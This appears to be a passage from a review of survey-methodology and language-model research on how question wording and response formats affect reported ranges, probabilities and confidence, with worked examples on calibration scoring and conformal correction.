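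Much of the research on wording measures only how much people disagree with each other. Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw, Topa and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of question wording on consumers' reported inflation expectations*, randomly assigned people to questions about "inflation", "prices in general" or "prices you pay". Answers about "inflation" were lower and closer together, while the two price questions produced similar results. People asked about prices thought more about their own experiences of prices, especially extreme ones, and this accounted for the difference. An earlier version, *The Effect of Question Wording on Reported Expectations and Perceptions of Inflation* (2010), reports that answers to the two price questions followed expected increases in food and transport prices more closely than answers about inflation did. This was not true of expected increases in housing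 costs, which were smaller and probably less noticeable.

Wording can also change which belief a respondent reports, which is different from leading her to narrow a range to make it useful. She can believe that food prices will rise by 6% and that overall inflation will be 3%. She reports 6% when she takes the question to be about her shopping and 3% when it mentions inflation. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and neither answer shows how sure she is.

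*Measuring expectations of inflation* (Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and colleagues, 2017) reports a Dutch experiment from April 2014 that shows how much disagreement can depend on a few answers. The experiment randomly assigned members of an internet panel to a web survey or an interview at home, and to questions about "prices in general" or "inflation". Everyone could then revise their answers, which were repeated back to them with the question "Is that correct?"

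On the web, the average expectation fell from 2.6% to 2.1% after this prompt, and the standard deviation across people fell from 6.6 points to 3.6. In the interviews, the average stayed at 1.5% and the standard deviation at 3.0 points. Only 4.7% of people without a college education and 1.7% of those with one revised their answers. Among people whose first answer was above 5%, 19% revised it, compared with 3% of others. So a small number of extreme answers, some of which may have been slips, had produced much of the disagreement on the web.

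Respondents may also take the prompt as a hint that their answer looks wrong. That would be a reasonable inference in the Michigan survey, which uses the prompt only when someone expects inflation above 5%. The Dutch researchers avoided singling people out by giving the prompt to everyone, but "Is that correct?" can still sound like doubt. People may be less willing to change their answer in front of an interviewer, which could explain why the interviews showed no change.

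Interviews could also reduce disagreement without making anyone surer, if some of the least certain people skip the question. People were most likely to skip it when an interviewer asked about "inflation". The researchers suggest that those who skipped it may have been uncertain people, who tend to give higher and more scattered answers.

The wording itself had a weaker effect in the Netherlands. Tests comparing the ranks of answers mostly found higher expectations for "prices in general", but an analysis of the averages found no overall difference.

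In Pavlova's experiment, people disagreed more and reported more individual uncertainty when asked about "prices in general" than when asked about "the inflation rate". The standard deviation of the single predictions across people was 7.1 points for "prices in general" and 6.7 for "the inflation rate". Individual uncertainty was higher by about an eighth with the bins and by about half with the three values. The response format changed individual uncertainty more than the wording did, which a study of single predictions would have missed.

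Pavlova also asked participants what they had mainly thought about. Everyday prices such as food and petrol were the most common answer with both wordings, at 47% for "prices in general" and 41% for "the inflation rate". Only about a quarter of those with the inflation wording said they had thought about the inflation rate. Among people in either group who had thought about it, the wording made no significant difference to the average prediction or to how much they disagreed. This comparison isn't randomized, because the wording may have influenced who thought about inflation. People with the inflation wording had also read a short definition of inflation, so the question's wording may not be the only cause of the difference between the groups.

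## Asking people how sure they are

A questioner who doesn't need a range can ask how probable a single claim is. In a two-choice question, for example, the respondent says whether Charles Darwin was born before or after 1800, and then how sure she is of her answer, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. The questioner can also state the claim ("Darwin was born after 1800") and ask her for a probability from 0% to 100%.

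### Why people look less overconfident than with ranges

In three experiments, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (*Overconfidence*, 1999) found little overall overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when they gave ranges. Psychologists call this difference format dependence. Moore and Healy, drawing partly on this work, report that people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than 50% of the time. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found less overconfidence when people judged ready-made ranges than when they produced their own.

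Measured overconfidence also depends on which questions are asked. Someone asked whether Rome or New York is further north might think of New York's cold winters and confidently give the wrong answer, although climate is usually a good guide to latitude. A quiz with many such exceptions makes people look overconfident. When researchers draw the questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large cities, the overconfidence often shrinks or disappears.

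Many studies report that overconfidence increases with difficulty, but Klayman and colleagues point out that common analyses mix psychological effects with statistical effects that are inevitable when judgments are imperfect. Suppose a researcher sorts questions by how many people got them right. The "hard" group will include questions on which people's usual clues happened to mislead them. People couldn't have known this in advance, so their confidence will be too high in the hard group and too low in the easy one, even if it is about right overall.

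Part of the difference between the formats is arithmetic. Suppose the respondent's belief about Darwin is half as wide as it should be, so that her 80% ranges contain the right answer only 48% of the time, a gap of 32 points. On a two-choice question about a year ten years from her best guess, she would be 90% sure and right 74% of the time, a gap of 16 points. This is about as large as the two-choice gap gets, and it almost vanishes for years very close to her best guess or very far from it.

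So two-choice questions are less sensitive to narrow beliefs. Still, an average gap near zero is hard to reconcile with beliefs this narrow, which suggests that some of the overprecision arises when people produce the range. The pragmatic account and naive sampling both predict this, for the same reasons as when people judge ready-made ranges. Li (2024) adds that different measures of precision correlate less than they should if they all measured the same thing. A respondent may therefore look overconfident in one format but not in another.

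### "How sure are you?" and "What is the chance?"

The questioner also has to choose a word for uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama thought it was "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. That uncertainty was epistemic, because bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound. Uncertainty about the next toss of a coin is aleatory. Most forecasts involve both kinds. The result of a football match, for example, depends on the strength of the teams and on luck.

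English has separate phrases for uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about chance events. It sounds natural to be "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile and to say there is "a 75% chance" of at least one head in two coin tosses, but odd to swap the phrases. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, looked for this pattern in 965 statements from the *New York Times*. Speakers used "chance", "likely" or "probability", rather than "sure", "confident" or "certain", in 71% of statements about the future and about 45% of those about the past or present. They also used these words in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, compared with 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

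Listeners draw matching inferences from the wording. In another of the studies, 105 students read that Colin was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament and that Shane thought there was "a 70% chance" he would win it. They then had to say which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. On average, the students matched the reasoning to the expected phrase in 7.8 of ten such items, compared with the five expected from guessing.

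None of this shows that the wording of a question changes the answer. In the same paper, 154 students picked whichever of two sentences sounded more natural for events such as their grades, then filled in a percentage. The average was 74.7% for "I am __% sure" and 53.2% for "I think there is a __% chance", but the students tended to pick "sure" for things they believed would happen. The gap therefore reflects which phrase they chose for each event.

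Only the last study varied the wording of a question about a fixed event. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to imagine that they had been in a large lecture with a friend, Tom, and to judge whether he had been wearing a cap. The students read that they had either a "vague sense" that he might have been or an "impression" that he was, and that Tom wore a cap either "a few times a week" or "almost every day". About half then completed "I am __% sure that Tom was wearing a cap yesterday", and the rest completed "I'd say there is a __% chance" that he was.

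The wording made no significant difference to the average answer, but it changed how much each piece of evidence affected answers. The feeling of having seen the cap had more influence when the question used "sure", and Tom's habits had more influence when it used "chance". Both effects were small, explaining about 3% and 4% of the variation in answers.

Such effects can cancel out. Suppose a respondent gives her memory 60% of the weight and Tom's habits 40% when asked how sure she is, but 30% and 70% when asked for the chance.

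| Memory suggests | Habits suggest | "How sure?" | "What is the chance?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 64% | 52% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% | 78% |

The average is 65% for both wordings, although each answer changes by 12 points. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the wording didn't matter.

Respondents may have inferred from "how sure are you?" that the questioner wanted to know about their memory, which could explain the result. Or the word "sure" may have brought one kind of evidence to mind. The researchers favour the view that people assess the two kinds of uncertainty with different mental strategies, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

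A questioner who knows which evidence respondents neglect could choose wording that draws their attention to it. For example, asking a respondent for the chance that her answer is right might lead her to think about how often she has been right when she felt this sure, which is what she needs to know to be calibrated. The cap study supports this only indirectly, because its questions had no right answers and it couldn't test which wording makes people more accurate.

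### When an event seems knowable

People also give more extreme probabilities, closer to 0% or 100%, when they think an event is knowable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked about "probability" throughout and varied other things. In their first demonstration, 34 basketball fans read that two teams would play on a certain date and gave the probability that one of them would win. Another 41 fans read that the teams would play on three dates, and gave the probability for the same game. Each fan judged only one team in each game. The average answers were:

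| Team that the question was about | One date mentioned | Three dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bulls (against the Pistons) | 72% | 63% |
| Pistons (against the Bulls) | 32% | 35% |
| Raptors (against the Hornets) | 73% | 63% |
| Hornets (against the Raptors) | 35% | 36% |
| Grizzlies (against the Clippers) | 61% | 60% |
| Clippers (against the Grizzlies) | 38% | 42% |

Fans' answers were further from 50% when the question mentioned one date than when it mentioned three. The researchers think the extra dates reminded fans that results vary even when one team is better. On the pragmatic account, fans may also have assumed that the questioner mentioned the other games for a reason, because people expect questioners to be relevant. Fans rated the teams' strength the same whichever version they read, which suggests that the extra dates didn't change their opinion of the teams. But fans who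 read about three dates didn't rate basketball as more random either, so the researchers' explanation lacks direct support.

The other studies varied the event or the respondent's frame of mind more than the question. In one, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated how knowable each game was on a seven-point scale. For each additional point on that scale, their answers were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In another, participants answered questions on twelve subjects. Their answers were on average 36 points from 50% for the relative size of two oceans, which they considered very knowable, and 10 points from 50% for a football match between Italy and Germany.

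That comparison has an obvious flaw, since the two football teams may simply have been more evenly matched than the two oceans. To deal with this, the researchers also had participants rate the strength of each side, such as the quality of each team, and then used the formula

p / (1 − p) = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

Here p is the probability that A wins, and k measures how strongly someone responds to a difference in strength. If a fan thinks A is twice as strong as B, she gives A a probability of 59% when k is 0.5, 67% when k is 1 and 80% when k is 2. Across the twelve subjects, k was higher for those that participants considered more knowable.

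In a comparison of temperatures, participants judged which of two US cities had been warmer the previous year, either on average or on an arbitrary day. The estimate of k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. If someone rated one city as one and a half times as warm as the other, the probability she gave that it had been warmer would be about 71% for the yearly average and 65% for the single day. This difference makes sense because a city that is warmer on average isn't warmer every day. Replacing "on average" with "on a typical day" therefore changes the event being judged as well as the wording.

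The final study tried to change only people's frame of mind. Before judging the weather in various cities, 100 students predicted a series of Xs and Os. Some were told there was a pattern to discover, and others that the series was random. Those who had looked for a pattern gave weather judgments 2.9 points more extreme than the others'. This is weak evidence for an effect, because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

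More extreme answers aren't necessarily less accurate. In the three studies where researchers could check accuracy, people who saw events as more knowable were worse calibrated but better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no reliable difference in the Brier score. People who saw events as more knowable scored better on easy questions, where people tend to be underconfident, and worse on hard ones.

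These results may help explain why trivia quizzes produce so much overconfidence, since the answer to a trivia question is entirely knowable. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite an experiment by Ronis and Yates in which people were completely certain of 25% of their answers to trivia questions but only 1.3% of their predictions of basketball games. Calibration on a trivia quiz is therefore a poor guide to how someone will do at forecasting.

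### What people mean by 50%

Someone who writes "50%" may believe that an event is as likely to happen as not, or may have no idea how likely it is. Surveys that ask about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, get a suspiciously large number of 50s. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, attribute the excess to people who think of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and use it to mean they don't know.

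A few people who answer "50%" because they have no idea can badly distort an average. If 80 people correctly give a risk as 2% and another 20 answer "50%" for this reason, the average is 11.6%, and the group seems to overestimate the risk almost sixfold.

In the two studies by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, the excess of 50s appeared only when people had to supply their own number, not when they chose from listed options. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested a similar remedy on a representative sample of the Dutch population. They randomly assigned people to judge probabilities, such as their chance of getting flu, either by writing a number or by marking a line from 0% to 100%. People who marked the line gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially if they were bad with numbers.

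Even when fewer people answer 50, they may not be expressing what they believe, because someone with no idea may just mark another point on the line. The Dutch study is somewhat reassuring, because answers in every format correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes. Where the formats differed, the answers marked on a line seemed to predict these slightly better.

*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* reports that adolescents and adults answered "50%" less often when asked what percentage of a population would experience something than when asked about the risk to one individual. It seems easier to say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know" about one person than about a percentage of a population. Children and less educated adults gave more 50% answers, and so did people judging events that seemed hard to control.

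A questioner can also ask people what they mean by "50 percent". In 2008, the US Health and Retirement Study asked people for the chance that shares would rise over the next year. Those who answered "50 percent" were then asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were "unsure about the chances". Researchers left the unsure group out of their analysis.

*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) shows how to identify uninformative answers without a follow-up question. An American survey had asked people for the lowest and highest possible value of a $1,000 investment in shares after a year, and then for the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who answered $600 and $1,100 would then be asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than $500. Her answer should be close to 100%, because even her lowest value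 is above $500. If she says 50%, her answers are so inconsistent that the researcher learns almost nothing from the percentage.

By this test, at least 65% of the "50%" answers contained no information. But they made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the others were round numbers such as 20% or 85%. A follow-up question that goes only to people who say "50%" will miss those others. Deleting every "50%" answer is no better, because it also discards the answers of people who really think the chances are even.

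Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, propose redistributing the excess answers of 50%. This can correct the overall pattern of answers, although it can't show what any one respondent believes.

### Words, numbers and frequencies

One reason to let people answer in words is that some use a number as a figure of speech. Another is that speakers in the *New York Times* sample gave a number in only 24% of the statements with "chance" or similar words and 11% of those with "sure" or similar words. But a researcher can't work out calibration from words alone, because there is no agreed hit rate for answers marked "fairly sure".

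Readers also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. Ülkümen and colleagues describe earlier findings that the probability people attach to a "likely" diagnosis depends on how common and how serious the disease is. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how well readers' interpretations matched a standard scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase. Readers agreed with the scale more, and distinguished low from high probabilities better, when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. This is good evidence for reporting probabilities as numbers, but it doesn't show that respondents express their own beliefs better in numbers.

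A third option is to ask for a frequency, such as how many slopes out of 100 would have an avalanche. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that this sometimes produced lower average answers than asking for a percentage chance. Whether the question was about 100 slopes or 100 days made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to give a low number when they imagine a rare event spread over 100 cases. A frequency question might also discourage "fifty-fifty" answers, as questions about a population do.

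### The chance of being right or wrong

A respondent who is 90% sure that she is right should say there is a 10% chance that she is wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether people do this. The nearest evidence comes from questions about an outcome and its opposite, such as those about the basketball games. When the question mentioned one date, the average probabilities for the two teams added up to 104%, 108% and 99% in the three games. When it mentioned three dates, they added up to 98%, 99% and 102%. So the answers were nearly consistent, even though different fans judged the two teams.

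Asking about being wrong could still have an effect that asking about the other team does not. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite studies in which people became less overconfident after thinking about how an event could have turned out differently. A question about the chance of being wrong might prompt the same thoughts, so that the respondent puts that chance at 20% instead of 10%. Her belief would then have changed, not just the way she reported it.

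Asking about both outcomes also separates two errors. If people give 90% to claims that are true 75% of the time, they may be too extreme, or they may overestimate the probability of whatever the question mentions. The opposite claims are true 25% of the time. If people are too extreme, those asked about the opposite claims will give them 10%, but if people overestimate whatever is mentioned, they will give them more than 25%. A question that lets people pick an answer and rate it from 50% to 100% can't distinguish the two errors, so it is better to choose the claim for them and ask half the respondents about its opposite.

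## Asking a language model for a range

Researchers have asked language models for ranges in much the same words they use with people, and the models' ranges are also too narrow. How much too narrow they are varies a lot between studies. Because the studies also differ in their models, questions and scoring, it is hard to tell how much the wording contributes.

### What the prompts asked for

Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 rough-estimate puzzles like the one about pennies and Pennsylvania. They tested three small models on half of the puzzles and used the other half to work out corrections. The prompt asked for a "confidence interval in the form [10^L, 10^U] with INTEGER L and U", at a confidence level such as 99%. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right answer 65% of the time.

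In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They asked for "the percentage and a 95% confidence interval as three numbers: value, lower, upper". Depending on the model and its settings, between 9% and 44% of the ranges contained the true value.

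*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about numbers that appeared in the news after the models' training, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search older articles before giving a 90% "prediction interval (lower, median, upper)". Hit rates, the share of intervals that contained the true number, ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%.

Both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% ranges contained 43% of the population statistics, while its 90% ranges contained 65% to 73% of the news figures when the prompt included background information. The choice of models therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between the studies. Their questions were also very different. Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data so that models couldn't recall a published figure, and they supplied no background. FermiEval is more lenient,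 because a range needs only to include the right power of ten.

The studies also lack usable answers to different questions. GPT-5-mini gave no usable range for up to a third of the population statistics, mostly because it declined or asked for clarification. At the lowest effort setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its text allowance on reasoning and gave no usable answer for 89% of them. A hit rate covers only the questions a model answered, which may be the easier ones.

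The phrase "95% confidence interval" could matter a good deal, because beside a percentage in a survey report it normally describes sampling error. If 20% of 500 people say yes, that interval is about 16.5% to 23.5%. A model could reasonably interpret the question as asking for this kind of interval, but the range it gives will then be far too narrow to reflect its uncertainty about the percentage. Hobor and colleagues didn't test other phrasings, so this remains a guess.

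Models do resolve ambiguities like this by interpreting the question. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked a panel of five simulated GPT-5.1 experts and another of five simulated Claude Opus 4.1 experts for the average ransom across all successful ransomware attacks. The experts' worksheet listed $550,000 as a typical payment and 30% as the share of victims who pay. Four experts on each panel started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. When the researchers made clear that they meant the average among victims who pay, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

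More reasoning does not reliably raise the hit rate. Hobor and colleagues found that ranges became wider relative to the estimates at higher effort settings, but the overall hit rate didn't change significantly. Qin and Andriushchenko found that between low and high effort, the hit rate rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 77% to 76% for GPT-5.1.

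### Whether a higher level brings a wider range

People hardly widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, and FermiEval's results for GPT-4o-mini look similar. The model's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. On a bell curve, a 99% range is 57% wider than a 90% range. If the model had widened its ranges by that much, and its errors were roughly bell-shaped, the share containing the true answer should have risen from 63% to about 84%.

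Larger and newer models adjust their ranges more when the requested confidence level changes. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, and all three gave wider ranges at higher levels. They didn't widen them enough, so the share of ranges that contained the true answer was further below the requested level at higher levels.

Comparing prompts that named a 90% confidence level with prompts that named none is the closest thing to a clean wording experiment on models' ranges. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75% of the time when the prompt named 90%, and 68% when it named no level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%. With 1,000 questions, seven-point differences are too large to attribute to chance.

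That is a stronger response than Yaniv and Foster got from people, whose 95% ranges were about as wide as their casual ones. But the models may only be partly following an explicit instruction, so the result doesn't show that they had inferred a wish for narrow ranges when the prompt named no level. A range with no stated level also can't be overconfident, because there is no level for its hit rate to fall below. Lorenz and Fritz requested "plausibility ranges" without a level, and these contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of questions. They warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

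### Percentiles, separate limits and fixed ranges

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking GPT-4o and o4-mini for a whole distribution. One prompt asked for a type of distribution and its parameters. Another asked for five percentiles, describing the lowest as a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". The last asked for a mean and a standard deviation. The respondent in the Darwin example could express the same belief by answering the first prompt with a bell curve centred on 1820 with a standard deviation of 15.6, or the second with lowest and highest percentiles of 1794 and 1846.

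The choice of prompt did not meaningfully affect accuracy or calibration. This is weak evidence against the idea that models narrow their ranges to be informative, because the percentile prompt gives each limit its own probability, as a separate-limits question does. But the model wrote all five percentiles in one reply after long reasoning, and none of the three prompts was an ordinary request for a range.

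No published experiment seems to have compared a model's ordinary ranges with those it gives when asked for each limit in a separate question, or when asked for "improbable" values. There also seems to be no such comparison for the four-step method, in which respondents choose their own confidence level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a version of the four-step wording, starting with the "lowest plausible value", but for use with human experts.

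In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) fixed the width of the range and asked models for the probability. The models predicted the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then gave the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. The researchers took the correct probabilities from US life tables.

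For predictions within one year, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the correct one was 9.6%. Over all widths, the five reasoning models were almost exactly right on average, stating 53.5% when the correct probability was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. People, too, are less overconfident about ranges set by someone else. But life tables are widely published, so these questions may be unusually easy for a model to calibrate on. Nobody seems to have had the same models both write ranges and judge them on the same questions.

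### A score for ranges

A hit rate rewards enormous ranges, so both FermiEval and QuantSightBench also use the Winkler score, which charges for width as well as for misses:

Winkler score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × d

L and U are the limits, and α is the share of ranges that should miss the true value, such as 0.10 for 90% ranges. d is the distance from the true value to the nearest limit, or zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, 2/α is 10, so this is the same rule as the payment scheme that deducts one point per year of width and ten per year of error.

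A respondent could offer either 1800 to 1840 or 1810 to 1830 as her 80% range for Darwin's birth year, and the wider range is her honest answer. A range scores its width in years plus 10 points for each year it misses by, and lower scores are better. Darwin was born in 1809, so the wider range scores 40 and the narrower one scores 20 + 10, or 30. If he had been born in 1805, the narrower range would have scored 20 + 50, or 70. The respondent doesn't know the year, but averaged over her own belief, the narrower range scores about 69 and the wider one about 55, so she should give the wider one.

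FermiEval measures width and distance in powers of ten. For GPT-4o-mini, it gives these results:

| Level | Hit rate, written range | Hit rate, token probabilities | Score, written range | Score, token probabilities | Score, corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the penalty for a miss grows with the confidence level. At 90%, the ranges built from token probabilities contained the answer far more often than the written ones but scored worse, probably because they were much wider. At 95% and 99%, where the penalty is larger, they scored better than the written ones. Epstein and colleagues could build these ranges only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other two companies didn't reveal enough token probabilities.

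The scores also help to interpret the flat hit rate. At 99%, each power of ten by which a range misses adds 200 points to the score. The written ranges scored 237.6 and missed 36% of the time, so unless they were very wide, those that missed were off by about three powers of ten on average. A few very large misses could account for much of that average. Still, the model could have widened its 99% ranges somewhat without catching many more right answers, so the flat hit rate doesn't prove that the ranges stayed the same width.

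### Correcting ranges afterwards

The "corrected" column comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that widens ranges according to past errors. In FermiEval it works as follows.

1. Collect the model's ranges for n questions with known answers.
2. Give each range an error score, which is the larger of L − y and y − U, where y is the true value. The score is positive if the truth is outside the range and negative if it is well inside.
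3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both limits of every new range outwards by that amount.

Suppose a researcher wants 80% ranges and has nine past questions, with error scores of −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 6 powers of ten. Only the five ranges with scores of zero or less contained the answer. The researcher uses the score at position 0.8 × (9 + 1), or 8, in this list. That score is 3, so each end of a new range moves outward by three powers of ten, and a range from 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10¹ to 10⁹.

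If any question could equally well have been in the old group or the new one, the corrected ranges will contain the answer at least 80% of the time on average, however bad the original ranges were. In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models' coverage close to the nominal levels. It also more than halved GPT-4o-mini's score at 99%, which shows that the extra width was worthwhile.

A fixed amount won't do when one answer is a percentage and another a salary. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided the distance between the model's estimate and the true value by the width of the model's range. They took a high value of these ratios, q, in the same way as above, and replaced each range with

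estimate ± q × original width

If a model says 20%, with a range of 18% to 22%, and q is 3, the new range is 8% to 32%. Hobor and colleagues found that q was typically between 2 and 5, and they describe this as widening the ranges two to five times. But under their formula, the new range is 2q times as wide as the old one, so these values of q make the ranges four to ten times as wide.

They also treat 15 past questions as enough for each model and subject. For 95% ranges, the formula needs at least 19, because with fewer it gives a position beyond the end of the list. With 30, which is about what they had, the position is 30, so the largest error alone determines the width of every corrected range.

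Conformal correction requires similar questions with known answers, and its guarantee applies to questions on average, not to each one. It also doesn't show why the ranges were narrow, because it would widen a range whether the respondent sincerely reported a narrow belief or trimmed the range to sound useful.

### A slice of the distribution, or a copy of people's habits

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory, which they call the perception tunnel, in which a model can infer a sensible distribution from the information it has but uses only a slice of it for each answer. The slice contains a fixed share of the probability, β, and its position is random. The model then gives the limits that would be correct if the slice were the whole distribution.

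If the full distribution is calibrated, a range with nominal level 1 − α will contain the truth β × (1 − α) of the time. With β at 0.65, that is 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, which is close to these predictions, but the value of β comes from the same plateau that the theory is meant to explain. The theory resembles naive sampling in people, except that it has the model using a slice of its distribution instead of a few remembered examples.

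The theory suggests a remedy called quantile adjustment. The researcher asks the same question many times and, for a 90% range, takes the 5th percentile of all the lower limits and the 95th percentile of all the upper limits. If β is 0.65, the lower limits fall evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of those limits is then at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the full distribution, as intended. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β if the theory is true, but they report no results from trying it.

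They also suggest how a tunnel might arise in models that reason before answering. After a model reaches an estimate of 10¹¹, it writes a range around that figure, although on another attempt it might have reached 10¹³. Each range then reflects one line of reasoning and leaves out how much the estimate varies between attempts.

A rival explanation is that models copy the narrow ranges people write. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns how people express confidence, but not how accurate those people turn out to be. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that the percentages models attach to words such as "improbable" closely follow the percentages people attach to them, although models put "possible" at about 51% and people put it at about 37%. This support is indirect, because translating a word into a number is a different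 task from setting the limits of a range.

Copying would also produce a flat hit rate, because people's own ranges barely change with the confidence level. Repeating the question should distinguish the two explanations better. Suppose a model's full distribution for Darwin's birth is the usual bell curve around 1820. With β at 0.65, its 90% ranges should vary from about 1791–1825 to about 1815–1849. If the model is copying a habit of writing narrow ranges around a best guess, its answers should cluster around 1820, and quantile adjustment would hardly widen them.

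Another test is to ask for the lower and upper limits in separate conversations. The tunnel theory predicts that the average width would stay the same, because each limit still comes from a randomly placed slice. A model that has picked up people's way of answering should give wider ranges, as people do when asked for each limit separately. That result would not show why people do this, including whether the habit began as an implicature.

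### Reading a range from inside the model

Researchers could interpret a written range more easily if they could compare it with the spread of numbers the model might otherwise have given. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a way to estimate that spread before the model writes any digits.

The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, many series of numbers to continue. At the end of each series, they recorded the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it processes the series, and then had it generate the next number 100 times. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven percentiles of the generated numbers from the hidden states alone. One part of the probe predicts the power of ten and another predicts the value within it, so that large numbers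 don't outweigh small ones.

The training penalty for each percentile depends on whether the prediction is too low or too high. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.05 for a prediction one unit too high. The total penalty is lowest when the prediction is the value that 95% of the generated numbers fall below. The 5th and 95th percentiles together make a 90% range.

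These 90% ranges contained about 91% of the numbers the model generated on artificial series and 88.5% on real data, such as counts of births and air passengers. The share fell to 82.1% for data sets the probe hadn't seen in training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

All of these percentages measure the probe against the model's own output, not against the truth. A probe could reproduce the spread of that output perfectly even if the model was badly wrong about the world, so the 91% doesn't show a better hit rate than FermiEval's 65%.

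The method is more useful for finding where a model's ranges become too narrow. A researcher could ask the model for a single number and read the 5th and 95th percentiles from its hidden states, then ask the same model to write a 90% range for the same quantity. If the written range were much narrower, it would be leaving out variation that the model's single answers contain. If the two ranges matched and both were too narrow, rewording the range question would be less likely to help.

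Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Piskorz and colleagues never asked for a written range, and their task was to continue a series, which is very different from recalling a fact. The probe also requires access to the model's internals and separate training for each model. Sampling the single answer many times would allow the same comparison without that access or training.

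## Asking a language model how confident it is

A range makes no sense when the answer isn't a number, so the model is usually asked to answer and then state how likely the answer is to be right. Whoever writes that request has to choose a key word, such as "probability" or "confidence", a scale, whether to ask for numbers or phrases, and whether to ask for one figure or several. Researchers varied all of these in 2026. Some of their results resemble how people answer questionnaires, while others look like a bias toward writing certain numbers, whatever the numbers stand for.

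### The key word

People who judged whether Tom had worn a cap gave more weight to memory when the question used "sure" and more to his habits when it used "chance". The nearest experiment on models comes from Xia and colleagues, who asked about a model's answer in seven ways. Five prompts requested a number: a "probability" between 0 and 1, between 0% and 100%, or between 0 and 10, a "confidence" between 0 and 1, and a "certainty". The other two offered thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once as a plain list and once with a letter beside each phrase. The researchers converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1 and calculated a robustness score:

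robustness = 1 − (1 / N) × Σ sᵢ

N is the number of questions, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the prompts for question i. Suppose a model replies "95%" to four of the five prompts that ask for a number and "90%" to the fifth. It picks "Highly Likely" from the list, which counts as 90%, and "Likely" from the lettered options, which counts as 70%. The mean is 90%, the standard deviation is 8.5 points, and the robustness for that question is 0.915.

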